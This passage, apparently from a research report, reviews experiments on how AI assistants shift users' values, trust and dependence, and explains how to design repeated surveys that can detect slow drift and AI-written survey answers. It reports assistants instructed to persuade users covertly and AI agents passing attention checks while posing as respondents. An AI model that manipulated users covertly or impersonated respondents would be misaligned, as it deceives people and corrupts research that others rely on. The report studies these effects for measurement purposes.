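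Timing may also explain part of the tenfold gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, in the same survey, but measured the covert effect later. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.06 SD when the researchers widened the window to seven days. This comparison can't prove that the effect fades, because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about.

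The experiment could overstate or understate how much AI conversations shift opinions in ordinary use. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the assistant argued with restraint, and participants knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. A company that trained a model to persuade, or had it draw on slanted sources, might shift opinions more.

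### Whether people notice

Asking people in a survey whether AI has influenced them would produce poor evidence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had people write about contentious issues, such as the death penalty, with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes moved toward the tool's position. Most participants were unaware of the bias or its effect on them, and The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

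The tool influenced people more than the same suggestions did when shown as static text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of its influence came from people working the tool's views into their own writing. The experiments measured attitudes in a survey after the task, so they do not show how long the shift lasts.

Warning people about the bias did not help, either before or after they used the tool. Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with people about economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that made systematic mistakes, and a warning reduced how much of its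 bias they picked up. People in both studies had a specific claim or answer to doubt. A slant in the wording of their own half-finished sentence may be harder to resist, although these experiments did not compare the two situations.

On a five-point scale, users in the covert experiment rated their assistant 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with an ordinary assistant rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it as much and used it about as often. Differences this small are almost no use for judging any one person. The researchers could detect them only because they could compare large groups whose assistants had different instructions.

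Satisfaction is also a poor warning sign. In the experiment with dilemmas, participants' ratings of the assistant's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not predict who had shifted. Teng and colleagues concluded that their participants were unaware of the persuasion because they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. Those ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, since people can like a chatbot and still realise it is arguing with them.

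### Trust in assistants and turning to them instead of people

People can become more willing to confide in an assistant without anyone trying to persuade them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study with OpenAI that asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The study randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

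| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use alone was therefore not enough to change the preference. The free-choice group is the closest to ordinary life. Only about 10 percent of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, yet its preference for AI rose nearly as much as the personal group's. Its smaller decline in choosing people was not statistically distinguishable from the change in the non-personal group.

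The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the researchers excluded those who missed many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. The results therefore describe people who kept up a routine, and they come from GPT-4o, now an old model. The study recorded whom people said they would choose, but not whom they actually went to or whether the preference lasted after the daily sessions ended.

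The same paper reports two shorter experiments, in which 944 people said whether they would prefer to talk to AI or a human stranger, then spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but most of the gap came from people who turned away from AI after talking to a stranger. By the paper's own counts, the share preferring AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent in that group, while in the AI group it barely changed, from about 68 percent to 70.1 percent.

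People who talked to AI came away with a better opinion of it, rating its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. It was mainly those who had wanted to talk to AI in the first place who rated the conversation more highly than people rated talking to a stranger. The strangers were other participants, so the experiments provide little evidence of how AI would compare with friends or trained counsellors.

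*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also found that trust grew over five days. Its 992 participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model remembered earlier sessions for some participants, used a questionnaire about them for others, and had no personal information about the rest. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model each day, found it more competent and useful, and became readier to follow its advice. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how quickly closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness grew.

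This is the only one of these experiments that asked about norms. After five days, participants agreed more strongly that it is acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, or to tell them intimate things. The increase was smallest for seeking advice (0.17 points) and largest for telling them intimate things (0.74 points). But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how the answers would have changed without one. Participants may have come to see taking relationship advice from a chatbot as more acceptable because they were paid to do it.

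Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking humans for advice, except in the questionnaire group. The difference between that group and the one without personalisation was statistically clear for subject-matter experts but not quite for friends. The researchers suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. They did not test this, but the result is a reason to ask about human advisers separately, since someone can come to trust chatbots more without losing trust in friends.

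These experiments show changes in trust and preference that could lead to dependence, but they did not measure dependence itself. None asked participants to cut down their use or checked whether the assistant had replaced an ability or a relationship. Observational studies of heavy users examine dependence more directly.

### What sizes and durations to look for

The main results do not share a common scale, but putting them side by side shows how much depends on the design.

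| What the assistant did | Exposure | First measured shift | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed a dilemma without advising | Up to 10 minutes | 0.37 to 0.51 SD toward personal focus | Not detectable after the next task |
| Argued about moral scenarios | Four brief conversations | 0.18 SD on the overall index | 0.41 SD after two weeks |
| Argued openly about basic income | One conversation | 0.36 SD | Not measured |
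| Spoke well of social media | One assigned task | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks |
| Argued covertly about basic income | Eight weeks | 0.034 SD | Not measured |
| Discussed personal topics | 28 days | 11.6 points more choosing AI | Not measured |

The small result for covert persuasion is more reassuring about a company that secretly pushes one policy than about a slant that nobody intended. An assistant can argue for basic income only in conversations where the topic fits, and the covert assistant reached 60 percent of its users in eight weeks. A tendency to dwell on salary and status can affect any conversation about work, family or where to live, so it could reach nearly everyone who asks for advice, without any out-of-place remark to arouse suspicion. A shift in how much people value success could also influence many decisions, while a shift of the same size on basic income might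 change one vote.

Such a slant leads to drift only if the effects of separate conversations last and add up. An effect of 0.001 SD per conversation would be far too small for any of these experiments to detect, but if it accumulated, a hundred conversations a year would move people by 0.1 SD. Even a thousand conversations would cause no lasting shift if each effect faded before the next conversation. The covert experiment is mildly encouraging because more persuasive conversations did not produce a larger shift, but it tested only passing mentions of one policy. No experiment here followed people's value priorities through months of ordinary advice.

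Large effects in the laboratory do not show that a society is changing. Researchers chose the subject, paid people to discuss it and usually measured the result before participants could hear counterarguments from anyone else. Two of the experiments also pushed people away from their initial views. If supporters of basic income became less favourable and opponents more favourable, the average might not move at all, and a national survey would show only that opinions had become less spread out. To move the average, an assistant has to push most people the same way, as the three models did with personal focus, and the effect has to last despite everything else that influences them.

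A programme should expect values and political views to shift by less than 0.1 SD over several months, not by the 0.4 SD seen after a single conversation. Willingness to confide in AI may change faster, by several percentage points in a month among people who use it for personal matters. Surveys should record when each respondent last used an assistant and what they discussed, because an answer given ten minutes after a conversation may reflect that conversation more than any lasting change.

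## Running repeated surveys that can show slow change

A shift of less than 0.1 SD is hard to detect in a survey, because a reworded question or a different mix of respondents can easily move the average by more than that. Researchers who want to detect such shifts have to decide, roughly in this order, what to ask, how to word it, whether to question the same people each time, how to record their use of AI, how long to wait between waves, and what result will count as a change. Most of these decisions are hard to revise after the first wave.

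### What existing surveys already cover

The longest records come from surveys that began well before AI assistants. The General Social Survey has followed American attitudes since 1972, as NORC's *2026 Media Coverage Highlights* (2026) describes, and now runs every two years. The European Social Survey (2024) began in 2002, and every round asks about social trust and media use and includes Schwartz's short values scale. The World Values Survey covers more of the world, but its waves are several years apart. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

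These surveys have started to ask what people think of AI. The 2024 General Social Survey included questions about AI replacing human work, and NORC (2026) presented results from them. The World Values Survey's Greek questionnaire (2025) asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, but its list of news sources, which includes newspapers and conversations with friends, omits AI assistants. These questions cannot separate users from non-users, because a person's opinion of AI does not show whether they use it.

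Surveys that do record AI use are newer, and most of their questions are about AI itself. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from its standing American Trends Panel in February 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks Americans how often they used AI in the past month and reports answers separately for non-users, light users and heavy users. In Northern Ireland, ARK, which publishes the Life and Times Survey, added questions in 2025 on how people use AI. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardized global data existed before Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which covers AI use in more than 140 countries.

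| Survey | How often | What it offers | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Every several years | Values, norms, trust in people and institutions | Whether AI is good or bad for humanity |
| European Social Survey | About every two years | Values, social trust, media use | Attitudes to AI, in a separate panel in 2024 and 2025 |
| General Social Survey | Every two years | American attitudes and behaviour since 1972 | AI replacing human work (2024) |
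| Pew's American Trends Panel | Several times a year | American opinion on many subjects | Use of AI and views of it |

The separate European panel, CRONOS-3, ran for five waves in 11 countries, according to CESSDA, a consortium of data archives. A new programme could add most by asking the same people a full set of questions about their values and a full set about their AI use.

### Choosing the questions

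The European Social Survey's 20 values items fit more easily into a long interview than the PVQ-RR does, but they measure most of the 19 values with one question each instead of three. To measure norms, a survey should ask both what respondents approve of and what they think people around them approve of. Someone may see nothing wrong with asking a chatbot about a marriage but believe that the neighbours would disapprove. To measure trust, the survey should ask separately about AI assistants, friends and experts. It should also ask whom the respondent last went to for advice on a personal matter, because that question is harder to answer with a general impression.

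Survey questions about attitudes to AI cannot replace questions about dependence on it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 American adults from June 2024 to August 2025. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, on a scale from 5 to 20. Over the same period, their positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. A survey that asked only about positive attitudes would have suggested that people were turning away from AI, while subtracting negative attitudes from positive ones would have shown almost no change.

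The rise is real within this group but is weak evidence about the public. All 114 had taken part in a five-week experiment in which most were asked to use AI for social and emotional purposes. By the end, those given that task did not differ detectably from the others, but everyone had spent weeks in a study about AI. Most participants also remained near the bottom of the scale, and only 41 percent scored higher than at the start.

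It is also unclear what such scales measure. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots still disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, which is on the disagree side. Their median answer to an item about emotional dependence was 1 out of 5, the same as for the other respondents.

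This is probably because many of the scales come from addiction research and measure craving, distress and loss of control. The young adults described something more practical. They opened a chatbot first for almost any question, let it do their coursework, felt unable to decide without it, and noticed their own skills fading. One programmer reported now reviewing code more than writing it. Both accounts could be right, since a person can hand a skill over to a chatbot without feeling any craving, and some people may call themselves dependent when they merely use a tool a lot.

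Several scale items correlated with people's own judgement, at about 0.4 to 0.5, so the scales may be usable for tracking change. But a programme should not use their cut-offs to report what share of the public is dependent. It should also ask people directly whether they feel dependent, and what they have recently done without AI, such as writing a difficult letter, settling a quarrel or making a decision about money.

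### Fixing the wording

Rewording a survey's questions can make slow change harder to measure. The European Social Survey used the same 21 values questions from its first round to its eleventh, then replaced them with reworded versions in Round 12, in 2025 and 2026. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) explain that the new items are shorter, gender-neutral and easier to answer without an interviewer, but warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but nobody can confirm this until the data have been analysed.

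Some items changed in substance. The old question on independent thought described someone who likes new ideas and being creative. The new one reads, "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions." AI assistants could plausibly affect both creativity and forming one's own opinions, but these are different values. A difference in answers between Round 11 and Round 12 could therefore come from the wording alone.

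Round 12 also moves from interviews to questionnaires that people fill in themselves. UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) reports that, to measure the effect of this switch, half the sample is being interviewed in person and half is answering online or on paper. Running both methods at once is the right remedy, and the same approach works for changes in wording. If a random half of the sample gets the old questions for one wave, the difference between the two halves' answers shows how much the new wording matters. The new values items seem to have replaced the old ones without such an overlap.

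Small ambiguities need fixing before the first wave. When Sommer and colleagues tested the new items with 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are now. The revised introduction asks how much each person described is like the respondent "now". A question about AI could raise the same doubt in someone who has recently started or stopped using it heavily.

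### Fresh samples, a panel or both

Researchers can survey a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or the same people each time (a panel). New samples reflect changes in the population, including the arrival of young adults and new immigrants. Panels are much better for detecting small changes, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For two fresh samples, the number of people needed in each is

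15.7 / d²

where d is the shift in SDs. In a panel, the number becomes

15.7 × (1 − r) / d²

where r is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves. If r is 0.7, a panel needs only 30 percent as many people per wave. That is a reasonable assumption for a fairly stable trait. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people's motivation for using AI correlated at 0.75 over a year.

| Shift to detect | Fresh samples: people per wave | Panel with r = 0.7: people answering both waves |
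|---|---|---|
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,100 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 1,880 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 470 |

The first row shows the effect found in the eight-week covert persuasion experiment. Few surveys could detect a shift that small. Comparing two fresh samples as large as Pew's would detect a shift of about 0.055 SD, and comparing two national samples of 1,500 would detect one of about 0.1 SD. These figures also assume simple random samples. If weighting cuts the effective sample by a third, a survey needs 50% more people to detect the same shift.

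Comparing groups requires far more people. A panel split evenly between AI users and non-users would need about 1,900 people to show that users moved 0.1 SD more than non-users, and about 16,300 to show a difference of 0.034 SD. Non-users are also becoming scarce. In one wave in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had 195 of them among 1,330 respondents. Two samples of 195 non-users could reveal only a shift of about 0.28 SD or more.

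If a programme can afford both designs, it should use a panel to find small shifts and a fresh sample in each wave to check that the panel still resembles the public. If it can afford only one, it should use a panel when it most needs to know which people changed, and fresh samples when it most needs to know what the whole population now thinks.

### Recording AI use

Questions about AI use need fixed wording, just as questions about values do. Suh and colleagues asked about five AI services on a daily scale in 2024, then about thirteen on a weekly scale in 2025. The new list suited 2025 better, but because the questions changed, the study cannot show whether participants were using AI more by the time their dependence had risen. It is safer to keep the old question and add the new one.

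An expert group of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends in its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) that household surveys use a common definition of AI and ask only about conscious use. Asking only about conscious use is sensible, since people cannot report what they did not notice, but surveys then miss some exposure. When Pew Research Center asked whether people ever read the AI summaries above search results, 60 percent said yes, 30 percent said no and 10 percent were not sure.

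The questions should cover what people use AI for as well as how often. In the study by Suh and colleagues, difficulty controlling AI use correlated at 0.69 with using AI for emotional purposes and at 0.44 with frequency of use. Both scales mention turning to AI to handle feelings, which may explain part of the first correlation, but the pattern held when the researchers removed the overlapping item. Milton and colleagues found that people who felt dependent used chatbots more often than others, but their sessions did not clearly differ in length.

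A useful minimum is to ask how often people use AI, what they use it for, which assistant they use most, and when they last had a conversation with one. These questions belong at the end of the survey because respondents who see them first may guess what the researchers are looking for and answer the values questions with AI in mind.

### Setting the interval

A survey with only two waves can miss changes that happen between them. Suh and colleagues measured participants' motivation for using AI three times. On a four-point scale, it rose from 2.13 to 2.36 during the five-week experiment, then fell to 2.17 over the following year. With only the first and last waves, the researchers would have seen a rise of 0.04 and concluded that little had changed.

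Extra waves are mainly useful for showing the shape of a change. Suppose values drift steadily by 0.1 SD over four years. Detecting that drift by surveying fresh samples at the start and end takes 1,570 people each time. With five annual waves, it still takes about 1,260 people each time, or twice as many overall. But the annual survey can show whether the change came gradually, suddenly or in a burst that faded.

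A survey can reasonably ask about values once a year, always in the same month so that the effects of holidays and school terms aren't mistaken for trends. Trust in AI and dependence on it may change faster, so a subgroup of respondents can answer a few questions about them every three or four months. NORC asked about AI use at roughly that pace, in April, August and November 2025, for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

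### Why the average is not enough

When assistants push people in opposite directions, the average may not move, and the effect on the spread of answers depends on who moves which way. Suppose answers start out on a bell curve and every person moves 0.1 standard deviations, half up and half down.

| Direction of the push | Average | SD of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the middle, so that each person's lean grows | Unchanged | Up 8 percent |
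| Toward the middle | Unchanged | Down 8 percent |
| Unrelated to the person's starting view | Unchanged | Up 0.5 percent |

Reporting the standard deviation reveals the first two patterns, and about 1,300 people per wave are enough to detect an 8 percent change in it. Detecting the third pattern this way would take more than 300,000 people per wave. The only practical way to find it is to divide respondents by something that might predict which way their views moved, such as which assistant they use, and see whether the groups have moved apart.

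The SD can mislead when most answers are at one end of a scale, as they are for dependence. If a few people become very dependent and the rest do not change, both the average and the SD rise. In that case, the survey should report the share of people above several fixed scores, which shows that a minority has changed a lot.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a change

The more values a survey tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to have changed by chance. If a survey tests 19 independent values at the 5 percent level and none has changed, there is still a 62 percent chance that at least one test will look significant. Researchers guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing a dated plan before they collect the data. The plan should name a few main outcomes, such as the four groups of values, and correct for the number of tests. Dividing the 5 percent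 risk among four outcomes requires about 40 percent more respondents than a single test would, and dividing it among all 19 values requires nearly 90 percent more.

The plan also needs a smallest change worth reporting, set separately for averages and for dispersion. In a panel of 20,000, a shift of 0.02 SD would be statistically significant but could easily come from a trivial difference in procedure. With small surveys, researchers can mistake imprecision for stability. If two samples of 1,500 have exactly the same average, the population could still have moved 0.07 SD in either direction. A programme should claim stability only when the whole margin of error is smaller than the smallest change worth reporting.

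### Dropout

Panel surveys lose participants over time, often the ones who matter most to a study of AI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them (37.1 percent) responded again. Heavier users were less likely to return, with roughly 37 percent lower odds for someone whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return.

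A difference in first-wave answers between people who stay in a survey and people who leave is a warning sign, because it can produce a false trend. In the Character.AI study, average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first wave and 4.41 in the second, a gap of about 0.35 SD. But the first average covers all 1,182 people, and the second covers only those who came back. People with higher well-being returned less often, so some of the apparent fall comes from the change in who answered.

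Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by modelling change among the 439 and adjusting for the chance of returning. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use, more companionship and more personal disclosure a year later. Heavier use at the follow-up was associated with less time with other people in person and lower well-being. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second wave, so they could not check whether it had fallen. They also acknowledge that their adjustment cannot remove unmeasured differences.

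Most of the loss was avoidable in principle. By the follow-up, 59.5 percent of the original participants had left Prolific, the recruitment website, and the researchers had no other way to reach them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, more than nine in ten answered. A programme meant to last for years should recruit people itself and, with their consent, keep a postal address and a second contact.

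Paying participants also helps keep them in the panel. IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, ran a six-wave panel on AI that paid more for each wave and added a $10 bonus for completing all six. It invited only people who had answered the first two waves to the third. Over many waves, a rule like that shrinks the panel considerably. Even if 90 percent return each time, only 59 percent remain after five follow-ups. It is better to let people miss a wave and come back.

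The starting sample has to allow for dropout. To end with the 4,100 people needed to detect 0.034 SD, a panel with retention as low as the Character.AI study's would have to start with about 11,000. With the 76.5 percent retention that Suh and colleagues achieved, it would need about 5,400. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias that arises when those who drop out change differently from those who stay. For example, if the 37.1 percent who return have moved 0.1 SD on average and the rest have moved about 0.06 SD in the opposite direction, the average for the whole original group has not changed.

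### Answers changed by repeated questioning

Answering the same questions several times may change how people answer them, an effect called panel conditioning. Someone asked every few months whether they rely too much on AI may begin to watch for it, and may even cut down. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the share of participants reporting a mental-health condition rose from 47 to 68 percent in 14 months. Their health may have worsened, or taking part in a study about emotional uses of AI may have made them more likely to describe themselves as having a condition. The study had no fresh sample for comparison, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

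If long-standing panel members answer differently from newcomers questioned at the same time, that is a sign of conditioning, meaning that taking earlier surveys has changed their answers. Survey teams can counter this by adding new members in every wave, retiring old ones after a few years, and putting sensitive questions to a random part of the panel each time.

A panel of 4,100 people can detect a change of 0.034 SD in its own members, but its average is only an estimate of the population's. Comparing it with a fresh sample, however large, will not reliably reveal a difference below about 0.04 SD. Repeated questioning could therefore cause an entire 0.034 SD shift without the comparison reliably detecting it. A national programme should be designed to find shifts of 0.1 SD and treat anything below 0.05 SD as provisional until a different kind of evidence supports it.

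### Words that change meaning

People can come to understand a survey question differently even if its wording stays the same. One item in the new European scale describes a person who values making their own decisions about their life. Someone who now consults an AI assistant on every decision might still answer "very much like me", because choosing among its suggestions feels like deciding. Their score would stay the same even though their idea of making their own decisions had changed.

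Survey researchers say that questions have measurement invariance when people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whatever the year. They test for it by checking whether the questions about one value still relate to each other in the same way, and whether the answers to them rise and fall together. If the answers to one question change and the answers to the others don't, that question's meaning has probably shifted. The test needs several questions per value, which is a good reason to choose the PVQ-RR over a scale with only one question per value.

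Even three questions can change meaning together, and then the test misses the change. To help detect it, researchers can interview several dozen people every few waves and ask them to explain in their own words what a question means. They can also have the whole sample judge a short fixed story, for example one about a woman who asks an assistant which of two jobs to accept and takes the one it favours. If people in 2030 are more likely than people in 2026 to say that she made her own decision, the idea of making one's own decision has changed, and researchers can account for that when they interpret the other answers.

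### Age, period and generation

Suppose the importance people place on tradition falls by 0.02 standard deviations a year for a decade. Everybody may have changed together, which is called a period effect. People may care less about tradition as they get older, which is an age effect. Or each new generation may care less than the one before, which is a cohort effect. An AI assistant could cause a period effect or a cohort effect.

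No survey can fully separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because age is the survey year minus the birth year. A larger sample does not solve this, nor does a panel that follows the same people over time. If everyone's score falls by 0.02 SD a year, the data look the same as if scores fell by 0.02 SD with each year of age and each birth year started 0.02 SD below the last.

Sudden changes are easier to explain than steady trends. If every generation's scores had stayed level for twenty years and then started to fall at the same time, ageing would be a poor explanation, because people had been ageing all along. If scores had stayed level within each generation and the average fell only because younger people replaced older ones, the cause would more likely lie in how the young grew up. Researchers should therefore plot each generation separately and compare 20-year-olds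 with the 20-year-olds of earlier decades. A statistical model can give a single answer only by relying on an assumption, which is then easy to overlook. If a trend changes as AI spreads, the timing does not prove that AI caused the change.

### No baseline from before AI

A survey programme that begins now will first measure a population that already uses AI assistants. Asking people to recall what they valued in 2021 is a poor substitute for an earlier survey, because people tend to infer their past values from their present ones. Comparing users with today's non-users doesn't solve the problem either, because non-users are a shrinking and increasingly unusual group.

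The best remedy is to repeat old questions exactly, so that earlier answers can serve as a baseline. For values in Europe, the 21 items that the European Social Survey has just retired are more useful than their replacements, because they have ten rounds of answers from before or around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and one from after it. A programme could put the retired items to a fresh sample now, preferably in face-to-face interviews, as in most of the earlier rounds. The General Social Survey and World Values Survey have similar questions on trust and norms.

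Several survey rounds from before AI assistants existed are much more useful than one, because they show how much scores changed without assistants. If the average score for tradition usually changed by 0.05 SD between rounds, another change of that size needs no special explanation. There is no such earlier data on dependence on assistants, but the World Values Survey asks how often people learn what is going on by talking with friends or colleagues. If people report doing this less often, assistants could be taking over a role that friends and colleagues used to fill, and the survey can detect this without mentioning AI.

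## When AI writes the survey answers

Answers written by an AI model carry the model's leanings into the survey data, whereas most survey errors have nothing to do with AI and can push an average in either direction. Suppose assistants lean toward personal success, and some respondents let an assistant fill in the questionnaire. The survey will then show the public moving toward personal success even if nobody's values have changed, and researchers could mistake this for a real shift caused by AI.

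### Polishing, handing over and inventing

A respondent may write a rough answer and ask an assistant to tidy or translate it. This mostly affects questions that people answer in their own words, since they still choose which boxes to tick on a values scale. Another respondent may hand over the whole survey by pasting each question into a chatbot or using an agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself. The person is real, and a panel survey has their earlier answers on file, but the new answers come from the model. In the third case, somebody invents one respondent or several hundred and uses software to answer for them, to collect the payments or sway the result.

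The line between using AI to polish an answer and letting it choose the answer is blurred. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns about respondents whose use of AI shapes how they arrive at an answer as well as how they word it. Someone might ask an assistant how much tradition matters to them and tick the box it suggests. Their answer may be a fair record of AI's influence on them if they also settle such questions with an assistant in daily life, but it is worthless if they only wanted to finish the survey sooner. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the data.

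AI can also affect answers that people write by themselves. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) expect some participants to avoid phrases that might make them sound like a chatbot. No detector can remove this effect, because humans wrote the answers.

### The dispute over how serious the threat is

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI respondent can pass for a careful human one. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, gave answers that fitted its invented age, income and schooling, and stayed consistent with its earlier answers. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human.

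The artificial respondent never agreed with two of the statements on a scale that measures a wish for social chaos, whatever persona it was given. Westwood thinks the model's safety training was probably part of the reason. An artificial respondent can therefore pass every quality check and still bring a model's values into the results of a values survey.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this evidence does not justify talk of an existential threat. They accuse Westwood of conflating people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a survey panel without human involvement. Westwood tested only the second. To operate inside a panel, an agent would also need a believable account history and have to pass checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. They add that Westwood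 withheld the code, so others cannot verify the result. One of the five works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise it. They submitted the reply in February 2026 to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, and posted it themselves after the journal rejected it in May.

The reply is right that passing a test does not show how common such respondents are, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has measured this precisely. But the panel defences described in the reply work best against invented people, and a genuine member who has AI answer one survey has a real identity and account history. A drift programme also has less room for error than most research, because contamination that would barely affect an election poll could be as large as the shift the programme is trying to detect.

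### How common AI answers are

Estimates of how often AI answers surveys vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1 percent or less everywhere else. The flagged responses were mostly poor, more like the work of old scripted bots than of modern AI. Differences between platforms in how carefully people answered were several times larger than the effect of agents.

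Prolific funded that study and supplied its detector. In a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But the test covered only five kinds of agent, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot examine the tool. Prolific also sells such checks, and its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says in an open letter that it refunds double the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent.

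Chen, Urminsky and colleagues report much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). Between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed their AI tests, compared with 2.4 percent of people they tested in person. Some of those failures may come from careless humans, because people at home probably concentrate less than people in a room with a researcher.

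AI help with written answers is more common than the use of agents. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3 percent of Prolific participants reported using AI for open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked at behaviour instead, mainly whether people copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. In summer 2025 they suspected AI use by 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent. All 150 of their Prolific participants denied using AI.

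None of these figures comes from a panel that recruits people by post. In the volunteer panels that researchers use most, it was probably still rare in early 2026 for an AI agent to complete a whole survey, but routine for people to get some AI help with written answers.

Agents may not stay rare, because they have become cheap to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine publicly available agents through the same survey 40 times each. Each run cost between a little electricity and $1.81. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the survey, so someone could have run several of the agents at a profit. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The agents were easier to detect from their written answers than from their timing or ratings.

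Written answers are less useful for detecting AI when an agent imitates a particular kind of person throughout a survey. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing text detectors easily spot naive use of AI but do little better than guessing against such agents. Combining clues from a respondent's behaviour across the whole survey improved on the best detector by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues warn that targeted instructions to the agent can defeat individual clues.

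### What contamination does to a drift estimate

If people's values have not changed, the false shift between two waves is

(AI share in wave 2 × gap in wave 2) − (AI share in wave 1 × gap in wave 1)

where the gap is the distance between the model's average answer and the human average. Suppose there are no AI answers in the first wave, and in the second wave 5 percent come from a model whose average lies 0.7 SD from the public's. The survey will show a shift of 0.035 SD although no human being has changed. That is about the size of the effect that Velez and his co-authors found after eight weeks of covert persuasion.

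A constant level of contamination cancels out only while the model stays the same. If a company's update moves the model's average from 0.7 to 1.0 SD away from the human average, a steady 5 percent of AI answers produces a false shift of 0.015 SD. A larger sample doesn't help, and makes the wrong result look more certain. The spread of answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because even if every AI answer in the first example were identical, the overall SD would fall by only about 1 percent.

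Comparisons between users and non-users are even more vulnerable, because people who use AI every day are probably the most likely to let it answer a survey for them. If 10 percent of daily users do this and no non-users do, the daily users will appear 0.07 SD closer to the model. Researchers could easily mistake this for evidence that using AI changes people's values.

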